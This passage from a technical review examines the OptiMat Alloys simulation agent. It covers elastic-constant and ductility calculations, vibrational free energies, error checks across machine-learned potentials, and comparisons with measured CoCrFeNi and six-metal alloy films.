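A proper stability test has to include such competing phases explicitly. *First-principles prediction of high-entropy-alloy stability* (2017) does this for chromium, molybdenum, niobium and vanadium, comparing the BCC alloy with a Laves phase, a compound in which large and small atoms pack together in a fixed pattern. As the temperature rises, the atoms' arrangement, their vibrations and their electrons all shift the free energy in favour of the BCC alloy. Still, a sample annealed at 1,473 K contained both phases, presumably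 because the compound's lower energy outweighed these three effects. OptiMat Alloys could model the BCC alloy but not the Laves phase, which is not among its five structures.

### Stiffness from 180 small deformations

A crystal is stiff if it takes a lot of energy to deform it. The code slightly deforms the relaxed supercell in 180 ways. After each deformation, it lets the atoms settle while holding the cell's new shape fixed, then records the energy.

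The number 180 comes from the way the code combines strains. A strain has nine components, three for stretching along the axes and six for shearing. The code picks two components at a time, which can be done in 45 ways if it may pick the same one twice. It then sets each to +1% or −1%, which gives four combinations of signs for every pair. Finally, it looks for the elastic constants $C_{ijkl}$ that best reproduce all 180 energies:

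$$\frac{E - E_0}{V_0} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \varepsilon_{ij}\, C_{ijkl}\, \varepsilon_{kl}$$

In this formula, $E$ is the energy of the deformed cell, $E_0$ and $V_0$ are the energy and volume before the deformation, and $\varepsilon$ is the strain. The constants enter the formula linearly, so ordinary least-squares fitting finds them in one step.

In a cubic crystal, symmetry leaves only three different constants, $C_{11}$ (stretching), $C_{12}$ (coupling) and $C_{44}$ (shearing). A supercell with randomly placed atoms is not exactly cubic, so its three edges give slightly different values, which have to be averaged.

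With $C_{11}$ = 234 gigapascals (GPa), stretching CoCrFeNi by 1% along a cube edge raises its energy by only 0.8 meV/atom, far less than the potentials' typical error in formation energy. The method still works because a potential makes nearly the same error for the crystal and for its deformed copies, so most of the error cancels when their energies are subtracted. If some stress remains in the crystal, as it does in HCP cells with the wrong height, it raises the energy at a strain of +1% and lowers it by the same amount at −1%, so including both strains in the fit cancels its effect.

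The code then applies the Born criteria, which require every small deformation to increase the crystal's energy. For a cubic crystal, this means $C_{44}$, $C_{11} - C_{12}$ and $C_{11} + 2C_{12}$ must all be positive. An alloy that stays BCC only because the cell shape is fixed would fail the condition on $C_{11} - C_{12}$.

### From one crystal to ordinary metal

A piece of ordinary metal consists of many small crystals that point in different directions. For FCC CoCrFeNi in 500-atom cells, Hu and Turlo obtained $C_{11}$ = 234, $C_{12}$ = 143 and $C_{44}$ = 135 GPa with MACE. The bulk modulus is the same whichever way a cubic crystal points:

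$$K = \frac{C_{11} + 2C_{12}}{3} = \frac{234 + 286}{3} = 173\ \text{GPa}$$

The shear modulus does depend on direction, and its average depends on how the grains share the load. Woldemar Voigt assumed that all grains deform by the same amount. András Reuss assumed that all of them carry the same stress. Senkov and Miracle (2021), in *Generalization of intrinsic ductile-to-brittle criteria by Pugh and Pettifor*, give the formulas for cubic crystals, which lead to

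$$G_V = \frac{C_{11} - C_{12} + 3C_{44}}{5} = \frac{91 + 405}{5} = 99.2\ \text{GPa}$$

$$G_R = \frac{5\,C_{44}\,(C_{11} - C_{12})}{4C_{44} + 3(C_{11} - C_{12})} = \frac{5 \times 135 \times 91}{540 + 273} = 75.6\ \text{GPa}$$

Neither assumption is realistic, since neighbouring grains have to fit together and also push on one another. But the true value must lie between the two, and Rodney Hill proposed in 1952 to take the mean, which is 87.4 GPa here. Young's modulus, the resistance to being pulled in one direction, follows from the two averages:

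$$E = \frac{9KG}{3K + G} = \frac{9 \times 173.3 \times 87.4}{520 + 87.4} \approx 224\ \text{GPa}$$

Hu and Turlo report 225 GPa, averaged over 15 random arrangements. Voigt's shear modulus would give 250 GPa and Reuss's 198 GPa, so for this alloy the choice of average affects the result more than the differences between random arrangements do.

The gap is wide because the crystal is far stiffer in some directions than in others. From the same constants, Young's modulus is 126 GPa along a cube edge and 322 GPa along the diagonal through the cube. A common measure of this is the Zener ratio,

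$$A = \frac{2C_{44}}{C_{11} - C_{12}} = \frac{270}{91} = 2.97$$

which is 1 for a cubic crystal with the same stiffness in all directions. The agent also reports a universal anisotropy index, which works for every crystal structure and is zero when there is no difference between directions. For CoCrFeNi it is 1.56. A film or rolled sheet whose grains mostly point the same way can therefore be much stiffer or softer than the average of 224 GPa.

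All these values describe a crystal at absolute zero. The agent's heat calculation later gives a bulk modulus at higher temperatures but no shear modulus, so it can't fully account for how the metal softens as it warms.

### How much the elastic constants reveal about ductility

A ductile metal bends before it breaks, and a brittle one cracks. Engineers care a great deal about the difference, but no general physical model predicts it, as Senkov and Miracle point out. Researchers instead use rules of thumb based on elastic constants. *Theoretical and Experimental Investigations of High-Entropy (TiVNbTa)2AlC MAX Phase* lists the usual thresholds, and CoCrFeNi passes all three:

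| Indicator | Formula | CoCrFeNi (MACE) | Ductile if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pugh ratio | $K/G$ | 1.98 | above 1.75 |
| Poisson's ratio | $(3K - 2G)/(6K + 2G)$ | 0.28 | above 0.26 |
| Cauchy pressure | $C_{12} - C_{44}$ | 8 GPa | above 0 |

Two of these three pieces of evidence are equivalent, because Poisson's ratio, which measures how much a bar thins when pulled, can be calculated directly from the Pugh ratio. *A critical study of the elastic properties and stability of Heusler compounds* (2017) gives the relation between them. A Pugh ratio of 1.75 corresponds to a Poisson's ratio of exactly 0.26, so the two tests always agree.

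The Cauchy pressure is not independent either. David Pettifor interpreted a negative value as a sign of directional bonds, which make a material brittle. Senkov and Miracle showed that in cubic crystals his criterion is the same as Pugh's once the Pugh threshold takes anisotropy into account:

$$\left(\frac{G}{K}\right)_{\text{critical}} = \frac{3\,(3A^2 + 19A + 3)}{5\,(2A + 3)(3A + 2)}$$

The Pugh threshold for $K/G$ is 1.67 for a crystal with equal stiffness in all directions, and rises to 1.89 at $A$ = 2.97. CoCrFeNi exceeds the higher threshold by 5%, compared with 13% for the fixed limit of 1.75 that the agent's code uses for every alloy. Senkov and Miracle's derivation doesn't cover HCP crystals.

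In the 1950s Pugh compared dozens of pure metals and found that those with a low shear modulus relative to their bulk modulus were generally ductile. He proposed no threshold. According to *Effect of Alloying on Intrinsic Ductility in WTaCrV High Entropy Alloys* (2025), later researchers added the limit, and Pugh's reasoning neglects work hardening, the strengthening of a metal as it deforms. The paper on Heusler compounds also discusses a definition of ductility that puts the boundary at a Pugh ratio of about 2.3 instead. By that standard CoCrFeNi would be brittle, although in tests it stretches by tens of per cent before it breaks.

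The rule has the same weakness when applied to short-range order. Nitol and colleagues calculated stiffness values for CoCrFeNi that give a Cauchy pressure of +2 GPa for the random alloy and −10 GPa for the ordered one. Taken literally, the rule would mean that rearranging some of the atoms changes the alloy from ductile to brittle.

The indicators also leave out much of what makes a metal ductile. Metals bend when dislocations, line-shaped defects in the crystal, move through them. *A ductility metric for refractory-based multi-principal-element alloys* (2022) criticises the Pugh ratio and the Cauchy pressure for ignoring how easily dislocations move. It describes models of how dislocations form at a crack tip as more accurate, though they require a lot of computation. In *Ductility Design Rules for Tungsten based Refractory High Entropy Alloys* (2026), one alloy has a Pugh ratio above 1.75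 even though it contains chromium, which experiments have linked to brittleness.

*First principles-based design of lightweight high entropy alloys* concludes that such predictions are only qualitative for high-entropy alloys, which seems right. If two otherwise similar alloys have clearly different Pugh ratios, it may make sense to test the one with the higher value first, but a value slightly above 1.75 is not enough to call an alloy ductile.

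### Free energy from vibrations

Atoms in a warm crystal vibrate around their resting positions. The code calculates these vibrations with phonopy, a widely used program that shifts single atoms slightly and records the resulting forces. A random alloy has no symmetry to reduce the number of shifts, so phonopy must move each atom in a 48-atom cell in both directions along three axes, which takes 288 shifts. The code repeats this at 11 volumes, for a total of 3,168 force calculations. At 0.1 seconds each, they take about five minutes, in line with the 4 to 6 minutes that Hu and Turlo report.

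The forces determine the frequencies $\omega$ at which the crystal can vibrate, and the frequencies determine the free energy:

$$F(V,T) = E_{\text{static}}(V) + \sum_{\omega} \left[\frac{\hbar\omega}{2} + kT \ln\left(1 - e^{-\hbar\omega/kT}\right)\right]$$

$E_{\text{static}}$ is the energy with all atoms at rest, $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant, and the sum covers all vibrations, averaged over a grid of 20 × 20 × 20 wave patterns. The first term in the brackets is the energy that a vibration keeps at absolute zero. The second becomes more negative as the temperature rises, and falls faster for slow vibrations than for fast ones.

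This explains why metals expand when heated. When a crystal expands, its atoms move farther apart, the forces between them weaken and they vibrate more slowly. For a metal as stiff as CoCrFeNi, a 1% increase in volume raises the static energy by about 0.6 meV/atom. If that expansion slows the vibrations by 2%, which is typical, it also lowers their free energy at 300 K by about 1.7 meV/atom. The static energy rises with the square of the expansion, while the vibrational free energy falls only in proportion to it, so the total is lowest when the volume has increased by about 1.4%, or the length by 0.5%.

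The method is called the quasi-harmonic approximation because it treats the vibrations at each volume as perfectly regular, or harmonic, but lets them change with volume. The 11 volumes run from 90% to 110% of the relaxed volume in steps of 2%. At each temperature, the code fits a curve to the 11 free energies, using an equation of state by Pascal Vinet and colleagues. The curve has four adjustable numbers: the lowest free energy, the volume where it occurs, the bulk modulus there, and how quickly the bulk modulus rises under pressure.

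Thermal expansion follows from how the best volume shifts with temperature. The heat capacity at constant pressure is

$$C_p = C_V + \alpha^2 B V T$$

where $C_V$ is the heat capacity at constant volume, $\alpha$ the expansion of the volume per kelvin and $B$ the bulk modulus at that temperature. For CoCrFeNi at 300 K, the second term adds about 0.7 J/(mol·K), or 3% of the total.

The results cover 0 to 600 K. Over this range a typical alloy expands by less than 3% in volume, so the outermost of the 11 points mainly help fit the curve. 600 K is only 327 °C, well below the temperatures at which metallurgists anneal these alloys or at which CoCrFeNi was seen to decompose. For HCP alloys, the code scales all directions equally at each volume, so it can't show whether the crystal expands more along its height than across it.

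### Entropy that the calculation leaves out

The free energy formula includes only the entropy of vibrations. It leaves out the entropy of mixing, of electrons excited by heat, and of atomic magnetic moments that change direction.

The entropy of mixing cancels when a user compares FCC and BCC versions of the same alloy, because it depends only on the proportions of the metals and both models place the atoms at random. It does not cancel when the user compares the alloy with pure metals, ordered compounds or alloys of a different composition. For CoCrFeNi at 600 K, the missing entropy term is 72 meV/atom, almost as large as the formation energy. A user who wants to know whether an alloy will form has to add this term by hand.

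The electronic and magnetic terms may not cancel, because electrons can behave differently in FCC and BCC alloys. This matters more for some alloys than others. For CoCrFeNi up to 1,000 K, *Electronic effects on the radiation damage in high-entropy alloys* (2022) finds that mixing hardly changes the electronic and vibrational free energies, and that the entropy of mixing dominates. *Order-Disorder Competitive Cooperation in Equiatomic 3d-Transition-Metal Quaternary Alloys* (2021) omits vibrational, electronic and magnetic contributions for similar reasons.

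*Entropic Stabilization and Descriptors of Structural Transformation in High Entropy Alloys* (2023) seems to contradict this, because it attributes more entropy to vibrations than to mixing in alloys of niobium, hafnium, zirconium and titanium. But it refers to the alloy's total entropy, and pure metals vibrate too, so a large vibrational entropy can still make little difference to whether they mix. These comparisons don't show how large the magnetic difference between an FCC and a BCC alloy is, which could decide a close result in alloys rich in iron.

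### Unstable vibrations

An atom shifted from its site vibrates if the resulting force pulls it back. If the force pushes it farther away, the crystal is unstable and the calculation gives an imaginary frequency. For a single atom of mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $\kappa$, the frequency $\omega$ obeys $\omega^2 = \kappa/m$, so a negative stiffness makes $\omega^2$ negative and $\omega$ imaginary. Programs usually plot imaginary frequencies below zero. The free energy formula does not apply to them because it assumes that every vibration has a real frequency.

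OptiMat Alloys stores a yes-or-no entry for this dynamic stability with every heat calculation. The stability test is stricter than template matching, which only checks where the atoms came to rest. Like a pencil balanced on its tip, a perfectly symmetrical crystal can be unstable even when there is no force on any atom.

A structure that fails the test can still exist. Titanium, zirconium and hafnium are BCC at high temperature, yet calculations at absolute zero give their BCC forms imaginary frequencies. Large vibrations stabilise these crystals when they are hot, and the quasi-harmonic approximation can't account for this effect. The agent's free energies are therefore unreliable for BCC alloys rich in these metals, even those that exist in practice.

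## How the agent estimates its errors, tested on CoCrFeNi

A calculated stiffness or formation energy doesn't show how far off it might be, so OptiMat Alloys lets users repeat the calculation with one thing changed: the random arrangement of the atoms, the size of the model crystal or the universal potential. Hu and Turlo tried all three checks on CoCrFeNi, which has enough DFT results and measurements for comparison.

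### Three ways to repeat a calculation

- Users can ask for a new random arrangement, which changes the properties a little. Several repeats give a mean and a standard deviation, which is roughly how far a single result typically lies from the mean.
- They can change the cell size. If a property shifts noticeably between 48, 500 and 2,048 atoms, the smaller cell was too small to represent the alloy.
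- They can recompute a finished crystal with another potential. ORB, MACE and NequIP predict different energies for the same atoms, and the gap shows how much the answer depends on the choice of neural network.

Averaging over several arrangements also makes the result more precise. If the results for single arrangements have a standard deviation $s$, the mean of $n$ of them has an uncertainty of $s/\sqrt{n}$, so averaging 15 arrangements reduces the uncertainty to about a quarter of $s$. However, averaging reduces only the errors that differ from one arrangement to the next.

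### What the recompute tool does

For the third check, the agent calls `recompute_structure`, which relaxes a stored crystal again with another potential, starting from the atom positions the first potential produced. It recalculates the energies, the density, the remaining stress and the percentage of atoms that still match the structure type. It calculates the formation energy using the new potential's own values for the pure metals. The new database entry records the original crystal and the potential used for it.

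The tool then reports how the two results differ in potential energy, formation energy, density and structural match. Both calculations use the same arrangement of atoms, so the differences come from the potentials alone. Formation energy is more useful to compare than potential energy, because the zero point of potential energy can differ between potentials.

This comparison does not include stiffness. To check whether two potentials agree on it, a user has to request the elastic constants for both entries.

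### Results for CoCrFeNi

Hu and Turlo generated 15 arrangements of FCC CoCrFeNi for each combination of potential and cell size (48, 500 or 2,048 atoms). MACE and ORB worked at all three sizes, but NequIP ran out of graphics memory above 500 atoms, which left eight combinations and 120 model crystals. The preprint's results table omits the 2,048-atom cells.

The first four rows below are for 500 atoms at absolute zero, and the last three are for 48 atoms at 300 K. The ± values are standard deviations across arrangements.

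| Property | MACE | NequIP | ORB v3 (default) | DFT | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice constant (Å) | 3.531 | 3.547 | 3.539 | 3.544 | – |
| Formation energy (meV/atom) | 85 ± 1 | 68 ± 1 | 70 ± 1 | 77.9 | – |
| Bulk modulus (GPa) | 173 ± 1 | 183 ± 0 | 144 ± 1 | 172 or 209 | – |
| Young's modulus (GPa) | 225 ± 2 | 218 ± 1 | 179 ± 2 | 195 or 225 | 172 and 208 |
| Thermal expansion (10⁻⁶ per kelvin) | 15.2 ± 0.2 | 12.8 ± 0.3 | 14.9 ± 0.4 | – | 14.5 |
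| Density (g/cm³) | 8.37 ± 0.01 | 8.288 ± 0.001 | 8.37 ± 0.01 | – | 8.204 |
| Heat capacity (J per gram and kelvin) | 0.424 ± 0.001 | 0.423 ± 0.001 | 0.422 ± 0.001 | – | 0.45 |

NequIP's elastic results for 500 atoms come from only three arrangements, so the "± 0" doesn't mean there is no scatter. A standard deviation estimated from three values is uncertain by about half of its value.

The most accurate potential depends on the property. NequIP comes closest to the DFT lattice constant but has the largest error in thermal expansion, 12% below the measured value. ORB comes closest to the measured thermal expansion but is furthest from the more comparable DFT value for the bulk modulus. MACE matches that bulk modulus almost exactly, and its formation energy is slightly closer to DFT than ORB's.

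### Scatter between arrangements and between potentials

The choice of arrangement hardly matters for this alloy, and neither does the cell size:

| Property | Atoms | MACE | NequIP | ORB v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy (meV/atom) | 48 | 86 ± 2 | 68 ± 4 | 71 ± 2 |
| | 500 | 85 ± 1 | 68 ± 1 | 70 ± 1 |
| Bulk modulus (GPa) | 48 | 174 ± 2 | 181 ± 4 | 143 ± 3 |
| | 500 | 173 ± 1 | 183 ± 0 | 144 ± 1 |
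| Young's modulus (GPa) | 48 | 227 ± 5 | 220 ± 5 | 181 ± 6 |
| | 500 | 225 ± 2 | 218 ± 1 | 179 ± 2 |

The means barely change between 48 and 500 atoms, while the scatter falls to roughly a third. This is expected, because a cell with about ten times as many atoms averages over ten times as many local surroundings, which reduces the scatter by a factor of the square root of ten, or 3.2. By the same rule, going from 500 to 2,048 atoms would only halve the remaining scatter, to well under 1 meV/atom.

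Hu and Turlo conclude that 48 atoms are enough for reliable bulk thermodynamic properties if the potential is accurate. The CoCrFeNi results support this, but the alloy's four metals have atoms of similar size, and results for an alloy that also contains much larger atoms could scatter more. Running several small cells is a good way to find out, because they take less time to build than one large cell and also provide an error bar.

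The choice of potential affects the formation energy far more than the arrangement of atoms does. Formation energies from the different potentials range from 68 to 86 meV/atom across both cell sizes, while those of single arrangements scatter by 1 to 4 meV/atom. The disagreement between potentials reported in the preprint, about 10 meV/atom, is consistent with the standard deviation of the three values but understates their full range. If only the entropy of mixing is counted, the alloy would become more stable than its pure metals above about 570 K with NequIP's formation energy and 710 K with MACE's.

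For formation energy, all three potentials are still within 10 meV/atom of the DFT value. Hart and Pursley found that two DFT databases differ by nearly as much, 6–8 meV/atom, for a typical crystal. They also point out that an error tied to a particular element cancels in a comparison of two structures with the same composition. For example, if part of the gap between MACE and NequIP comes from how they treat pure chromium, that part would cancel in a comparison of FCC and BCC CoCrFeNi.

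The bulk modulus is a bigger problem. With the default potential, a user who built 15 arrangements of 500 atoms and computed the stiffness of each would get a mean of 144 GPa, 28 GPa below the 172 GPa from the most comparable DFT calculation. The standard deviation would be 1 GPa and the uncertainty of the mean only 0.3 GPa, so neither would reveal the discrepancy. These calculations would take six to nine hours on Hu and Turlo's graphics card, while a single stiffness calculation with MACE would have revealed the problem in about half an hour.

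Even the recompute tool could miss the uncertainty in the bulk modulus. Going from ORB to NequIP changes the formation energy by only about 2 meV/atom and the density by less than 1%, but the two bulk moduli, 144 and 183 GPa, differ by 27%. The bulk modulus depends on how steeply the crystal's energy rises when it deforms, and two potentials can differ on this even when they give similar results for the crystal at rest.

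### Which DFT value to compare with

DFT doesn't give a single correct value for the stiffness of CoCrFeNi either. Both bulk moduli in the table come from a 2013 study by Zaddach and colleagues that Hu and Turlo cite. Quasirandom supercells, the same kind of model that OptiMat Alloys uses, gave 172 GPa, and the coherent potential approximation gave 209 GPa. These values differ by 22%, almost as much as the highest and lowest values from the potentials.

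Hu and Turlo write that MACE best matches the supercell values and that ORB underestimates all elastic constants. ORB does underestimate $C_{11}$ and $C_{12}$, and therefore the bulk modulus, but it overestimates the shear constant $C_{44}$. Its value of 113 GPa is still closer to the supercell value of 109 GPa than NequIP's 132 GPa or MACE's 135 GPa. Because Young's modulus depends strongly on shear, ORB is also closer than MACE there, at 8% below the supercell value of 195 GPa compared with 15% above it for MACE.

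The coherent potential approximation complicates the comparison because it gives a $C_{44}$ of 146 GPa, higher than any of the three potentials predicts. On the present evidence, MACE is the better choice for the bulk modulus of this alloy, but it is unclear which potential predicts shear stiffness most accurately.

The measurements are inconclusive. The Young's modulus of 172 GPa comes from milled powder and the 208 GPa from a sputtered film, both measured by pressing a tiny tip into the surface. Hu and Turlo expect such measurements to give lower values than a perfect crystal at absolute zero would, because real samples are warm and contain pores, defects and internal strain. ORB's 179 GPa lies between the two measurements, but this may be only because its simulated crystal is too soft under pressure.

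Some conclusions are the same whichever potential the agent uses. The Pugh ratio of CoCrFeNi is 1.98 with MACE, 2.06 with ORB, 2.19 with NequIP and 2.29 from the DFT supercells. All four values are above the agent's threshold of 1.75 for a ductile metal, so every potential classifies the alloy as ductile, though the threshold itself may not be reliable.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

The three checks detect different parts of the error. For potential $m$ and arrangement $c$, a computed property is

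$$y_{m,c} = y_{\text{true}} + B + b_m + e_c$$

where $e_c$ is the deviation due to the arrangement, $b_m$ is the error peculiar to one potential, and $B$ is the error that all potentials and arrangements share. Averaging over arrangements reduces $e_c$. Recomputing the same crystal with a second potential gives

$$y_{2,c} - y_{1,c} = b_2 - b_1$$

so the shared error $B$ cancels and stays invisible. It includes the errors of PBE, the DFT formula behind all the training data, and anything that the simulation method leaves out.

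Heat capacity is the clearest example in the CoCrFeNi test. The three potentials agree to within 0.5%, and results for different arrangements vary by even less, but all three potentials give values 6%, or about 1.5 J/(mol·K), below the measured one. The calculation includes only the heat stored in vibrations, and electrons in metals such as iron and cobalt store an amount roughly equal to the gap at room temperature. A fourth potential would almost certainly give the same low value.

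Density shows a similar pattern, with all three potentials predicting values 1–2% too high. Hu and Turlo's own DFT calculation also gives a denser alloy than the measured one. Its lattice constant of 3.544 Å at absolute zero is 0.8% smaller than the 3.574 Å implied by the measured density at room temperature. Thermal expansion explains at most about half of the difference. The rest probably comes from DFT, although any pores in the sample would also have lowered its measured density.

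Even without any shared error, three potentials would be a small sample. If each is equally likely to be too high or too low, all three will be on the same side of the true value a quarter of the time, and two potentials will be half the time. The range between potentials is therefore a poor substitute for a confidence interval.

Hu and Turlo state the main limit of the checks, that "inter-model spread quantifies precision, not accuracy", and attribute it to biases that all the potentials inherit from their training data. They don't present the checks as a replacement for Bayesian uncertainty methods, which assign probabilities to possible errors. The claim in their introduction that the checks together yield "statistical confidence" is less careful. The checks can give good reason to distrust a result by showing that it depends heavily on the potential or on a single arrangement, but agreement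 is only weak evidence that the result is right.

Repeating the simulation with different arrangements also misses some error, because all the arrangements are random. If the real alloy has short-range order, its stiffness could differ from the calculated mean by several per cent, even though the mean's error bar is below 1%.

### Uncertainty methods for machine-learned potentials

A common way to estimate a potential's error is to train the same network several times from different random starting values and measure how much the copies' predictions differ. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) lists this method for several families of potentials, along with a version in which one network has several output layers. Comparing ORB, MACE and NequIP is in one respect a stronger test, because the networks differ in design and partly in training data,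 so their predictions can differ for more reasons.

OptiMat Alloys lacks calibration, which means comparing estimated errors with actual ones. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* does this for a large general-purpose potential. It uses a rank correlation to check whether the structures with the largest estimated uncertainty also have the largest errors. The estimates also need the right scale, because the ranking could be good even if every error bar were five times too small.

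Hu and Turlo already have data for a simple version of this test, because they compared three potentials with their own DFT results for 28 alloys. If the potentials disagree most on the alloys where they are furthest from DFT, their spread is a useful warning of error. The same data could show how large an error, in meV/atom, to expect for a given spread.

Calibration against DFT would still leave out the errors of DFT itself. Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, address this by training five potentials on different DFT formulas. They combine the five predictions with weights that add up to one, and then fit the average weights and their spread to reference data, mostly measurements. These data cover the energy needed to separate 222 molecules into atoms and, for 44 solids, the same energy along with the lattice constant and bulk modulus. The fit yields one central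 potential and four variations on it. If $z_0$ is the central prediction for some property and $z_1$ to $z_4$ are those of the variations, the estimated error is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sum_{\alpha=1}^{4} (z_\alpha - z_0)^2}$$

For example, if the variations differ from the central bulk modulus by 1, 2, 2 and 4 GPa, the estimated error is 5 GPa. Because the fit uses measured values, this estimate is meant to cover the difference from experiment as well as from DFT.

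Running the method directly takes 25 times as much computation as a normal simulation, because it requires five simulations and each needs all five potentials. Kellner and colleagues reduce this almost to the computation of one normal simulation. They let the potentials share most of a single network and reuse one simulation for all variations by reweighting its results. For the density and structure of 21 liquids, which were not used in the fit, the predictions were as close to experiment as the best available DFT reference, and the spread gave a usable indication of their reliability.

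This is much closer to what an experimenter needs than a comparison of three potentials that were all trained on PBE data. It would also suit OptiMat Alloys, since the fit uses lattice constants and bulk moduli, among other properties. But the liquids were pure elements and a few compounds such as water and gallium arsenide, and none was a metal alloy. Kellner and colleagues also had to remove some outliers before fitting, and three of their five DFT formulas are PBE or closely related to it. The method also wouldn't correct the heat capacity of CoCrFeNi if the missing part comes from electrons, which the vibration calculation ignores.

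### Which checks need a request

None of the three error checks starts automatically in the workflow Hu and Turlo describe, although they call the error estimates "built-in". A first question about a new alloy produces one arrangement of about 500 atoms, relaxed with ORB v3. Hu and Turlo criticise other agents because "users receive a number, not a confidence interval", but a first request to OptiMat Alloys also returns a number without a confidence interval.

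Other safeguards run automatically. The code checks whether each new crystal kept its structure type, whether its elastic constants describe a stable crystal, and whether its vibrations are stable. These checks can detect a collapsed crystal, but they don't detect a bulk modulus that is 16% too low.

The agent also averages without being asked if the database already holds several arrangements. When Hu and Turlo asked it to compare CoCrFeNi with a six-metal alloy, it averaged over ten stored arrangements of each. But someone had to generate those arrangements first, and repeating a question doesn't add any because the agent returns the stored result.

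| Check | What the user has to do |
|---|---|
| New arrangement | Ask the agent to generate the alloy again |
| Different cell size | Change the number of atoms on the chat page and repeat the request |
| Another potential | Ask for a stored crystal to be recomputed, then request its stiffness if that matters |

Changing the cell size leads to a new calculation because the database search takes the number of atoms into account. Hu and Turlo do not list the potential among the search criteria for this step, so a user who switches from ORB to MACE on the chat page and repeats a question could get the old ORB result back. Each entry records its potential, so users can check that two matching answers came from different potentials before treating one as confirmation of the other.

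For most questions, extra computing time is best used to repeat the calculation with a second potential and then, if the potentials agree, to run a few more arrangements. An experimenter without simulation training is unlikely to know this. The agent already has to end every completed task with a follow-up question, so after a first result it could offer to repeat the calculation with another potential.

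## Predictions for two six-metal alloys against measured films

CoCrFeNi is one of the best-studied high-entropy alloys, so few users would need an agent to learn about it. Hu and Turlo also tried OptiMat Alloys on two mixtures of cobalt, chromium, iron, molybdenum, nickel and tungsten that were missing from existing computational databases. They compared its predictions with measurements of a thin film that contains many mixtures of these six metals.

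### One film with many alloys

Wang, Pethö and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy alloy mapping in the Co-Cr-Fe-Mo-Ni-W compositional library*, describe a film 3 micrometres thick on a silicon crystal. They made it by magnetron sputtering, in which ions knock atoms out of metal sources and the atoms settle on the silicon. Spots closer to a metal's source received more of that metal, so each metal's share varied from about 5% to 40% across the film.

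The team mapped the film's structure with synchrotron X-rays and pressed a tiny tip into it to measure its mechanical properties. They also examined a few compositions with an electron microscope. Most compositions were amorphous. BCC crystals formed near the tungsten and molybdenum sources and HCP crystals near the cobalt and nickel sources, both with grains nanometres across. The film also had pores, which covered 4–8% of the area according to Hu and Turlo.

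Hu and Turlo chose one composition from each crystalline region. The agent can't model amorphous metals, so for most of the film it would have returned the properties of a crystal that did not form there. The comparison therefore tests whether the agent picks the right crystal structure, but not whether it can tell if an alloy will crystallise.

The predictions used only the MACE potential, with 15 random arrangements of each alloy. The BCC and HCP cells had 54 atoms, and the FCC cells had 48.

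| | Tungsten-rich, agent | Tungsten-rich, film | Cobalt-rich, agent | Cobalt-rich, film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | BCC preferred to FCC | BCC | FCC preferred to HCP | HCP |
| Lattice constant $a$ (Å) | 3.054 | 3.08–3.11 | 2.554 | 2.510–2.522 |
| Height $c$ (Å) | – | – | 4.171 | 4.128–4.139 |
| Young's modulus (GPa) | 236 ± 5 | 199 ± 8 | 215 ± 6 | 152–168 |
| Bulk modulus (GPa) | 258 ± 2 | – | 192 ± 2 | – |

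The agent's lattice constants are for room temperature and its moduli are for absolute zero. For the cobalt-rich alloy, both are for the HCP model, to allow comparison with the film. The film's lattice constants cover each whole crystalline region, which includes many compositions. Values measured at the exact spots with Hu and Turlo's compositions would test the predictions more precisely.

### The tungsten-rich alloy

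The first alloy is 7.6Co–19.3Cr–8.4Fe–20.7Mo–9.1Ni–34.9W, in atomic per cent. The agent calculated a lower free energy for BCC than for FCC at every temperature from 0 to 600 K, which agrees with the measured film.

This was an easy case, because three quarters of the atoms are tungsten, molybdenum or chromium, which are all BCC metals. The 19% chromium alone favours BCC by about 77 meV/atom, because chromium has a much higher energy as FCC than as BCC. Each tungsten or molybdenum atom favours BCC about as strongly as each chromium atom does. A simple, common rule of thumb also gets this right. It predicts BCC for alloys with fewer than about 6.9 valence electrons per atom and FCC for those with more than 8, and this alloy has 6.8. Wang and colleagues also relate the change of structure across their film to the number of valence electrons.

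The lattice constant is less clear. The film's values are 0.9–1.8% larger than the agent's, and Hu and Turlo suggest that the film is under tension, which would stretch the crystal. The stress this requires can be estimated. If a film is stretched by a fraction $\varepsilon$ in both directions along its surface, the stress is

$$\sigma = \frac{E\,\varepsilon}{1-\nu}$$

where $E$ is Young's modulus and $\nu$ is Poisson's ratio, about 0.35 here. With the film's modulus of 199 GPa, a strain of 0.9% requires about 2.6 GPa and a strain of 1.8% more than twice as much. Metals usually start to deform permanently at about a third of their hardness. The hardest part of the BCC region reached 7.8 GPa, which also gives 2.6 GPa. Tension could therefore just about explain the smallest lattice constants in the range, but not the largest, although those may come from spots with more tungsten and molybdenum.

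Tension makes the measured lattice constant larger only if the X-rays mainly recorded spacings along the film, because a film stretched sideways becomes thinner and the atomic planes parallel to its surface move closer together. Sputtered BCC films can also be under compression. *Synthesis and structure of refractory high entropy alloy thin films* (2022) reports overall compression in films of molybdenum, niobium, tantalum and tungsten with a fifth metal. Those films were made by high-power pulsed sputtering, which tends to compress films, so they don't rule out tension here.

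Hu and Turlo also say temperature and pores may contribute to the gap. But the value of 3.054 Å already includes thermal expansion from 3.036 Å at absolute zero, and pores don't directly change the spacing of atoms in a crystal.

Pores explain the difference in stiffness much better. Young's modulus falls by roughly 2% for every 1% of round pores, so 4–8% porosity would lower it by 8–16%. Heat also softens the alloy, lowering the agent's predicted bulk modulus from 258 GPa at absolute zero to 247 GPa at room temperature. If Young's modulus falls in proportion, the two effects together give 190–208 GPa, almost exactly the measured range. However, the Young's modulus that MACE predicted for CoCrFeNi was 15% above the most comparable DFT value. A similar error here would account for most of the gap even without pores.

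### The cobalt-rich alloy

In the second alloy, 38Co–10.2Cr–15Fe–8.4Mo–21.3Ni–7.1W, the measured lattice differs from the agent's prediction in the opposite direction. The film's $a$ is 1.3–1.7% smaller than predicted and its $c$ is about 0.8–1.0% smaller. Hu and Turlo infer that this part of the film is under compression. They consider opposite strains in the two regions plausible because the regions differ in composition and in how they grew.

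Compression along the surface would make the film thicker, so it can't shorten a crystal in every direction. Both $a$ and $c$ could still look too small if the X-rays measured them along the film in grains with different orientations. As with the first alloy, the explanation depends on how the measurement was set up.

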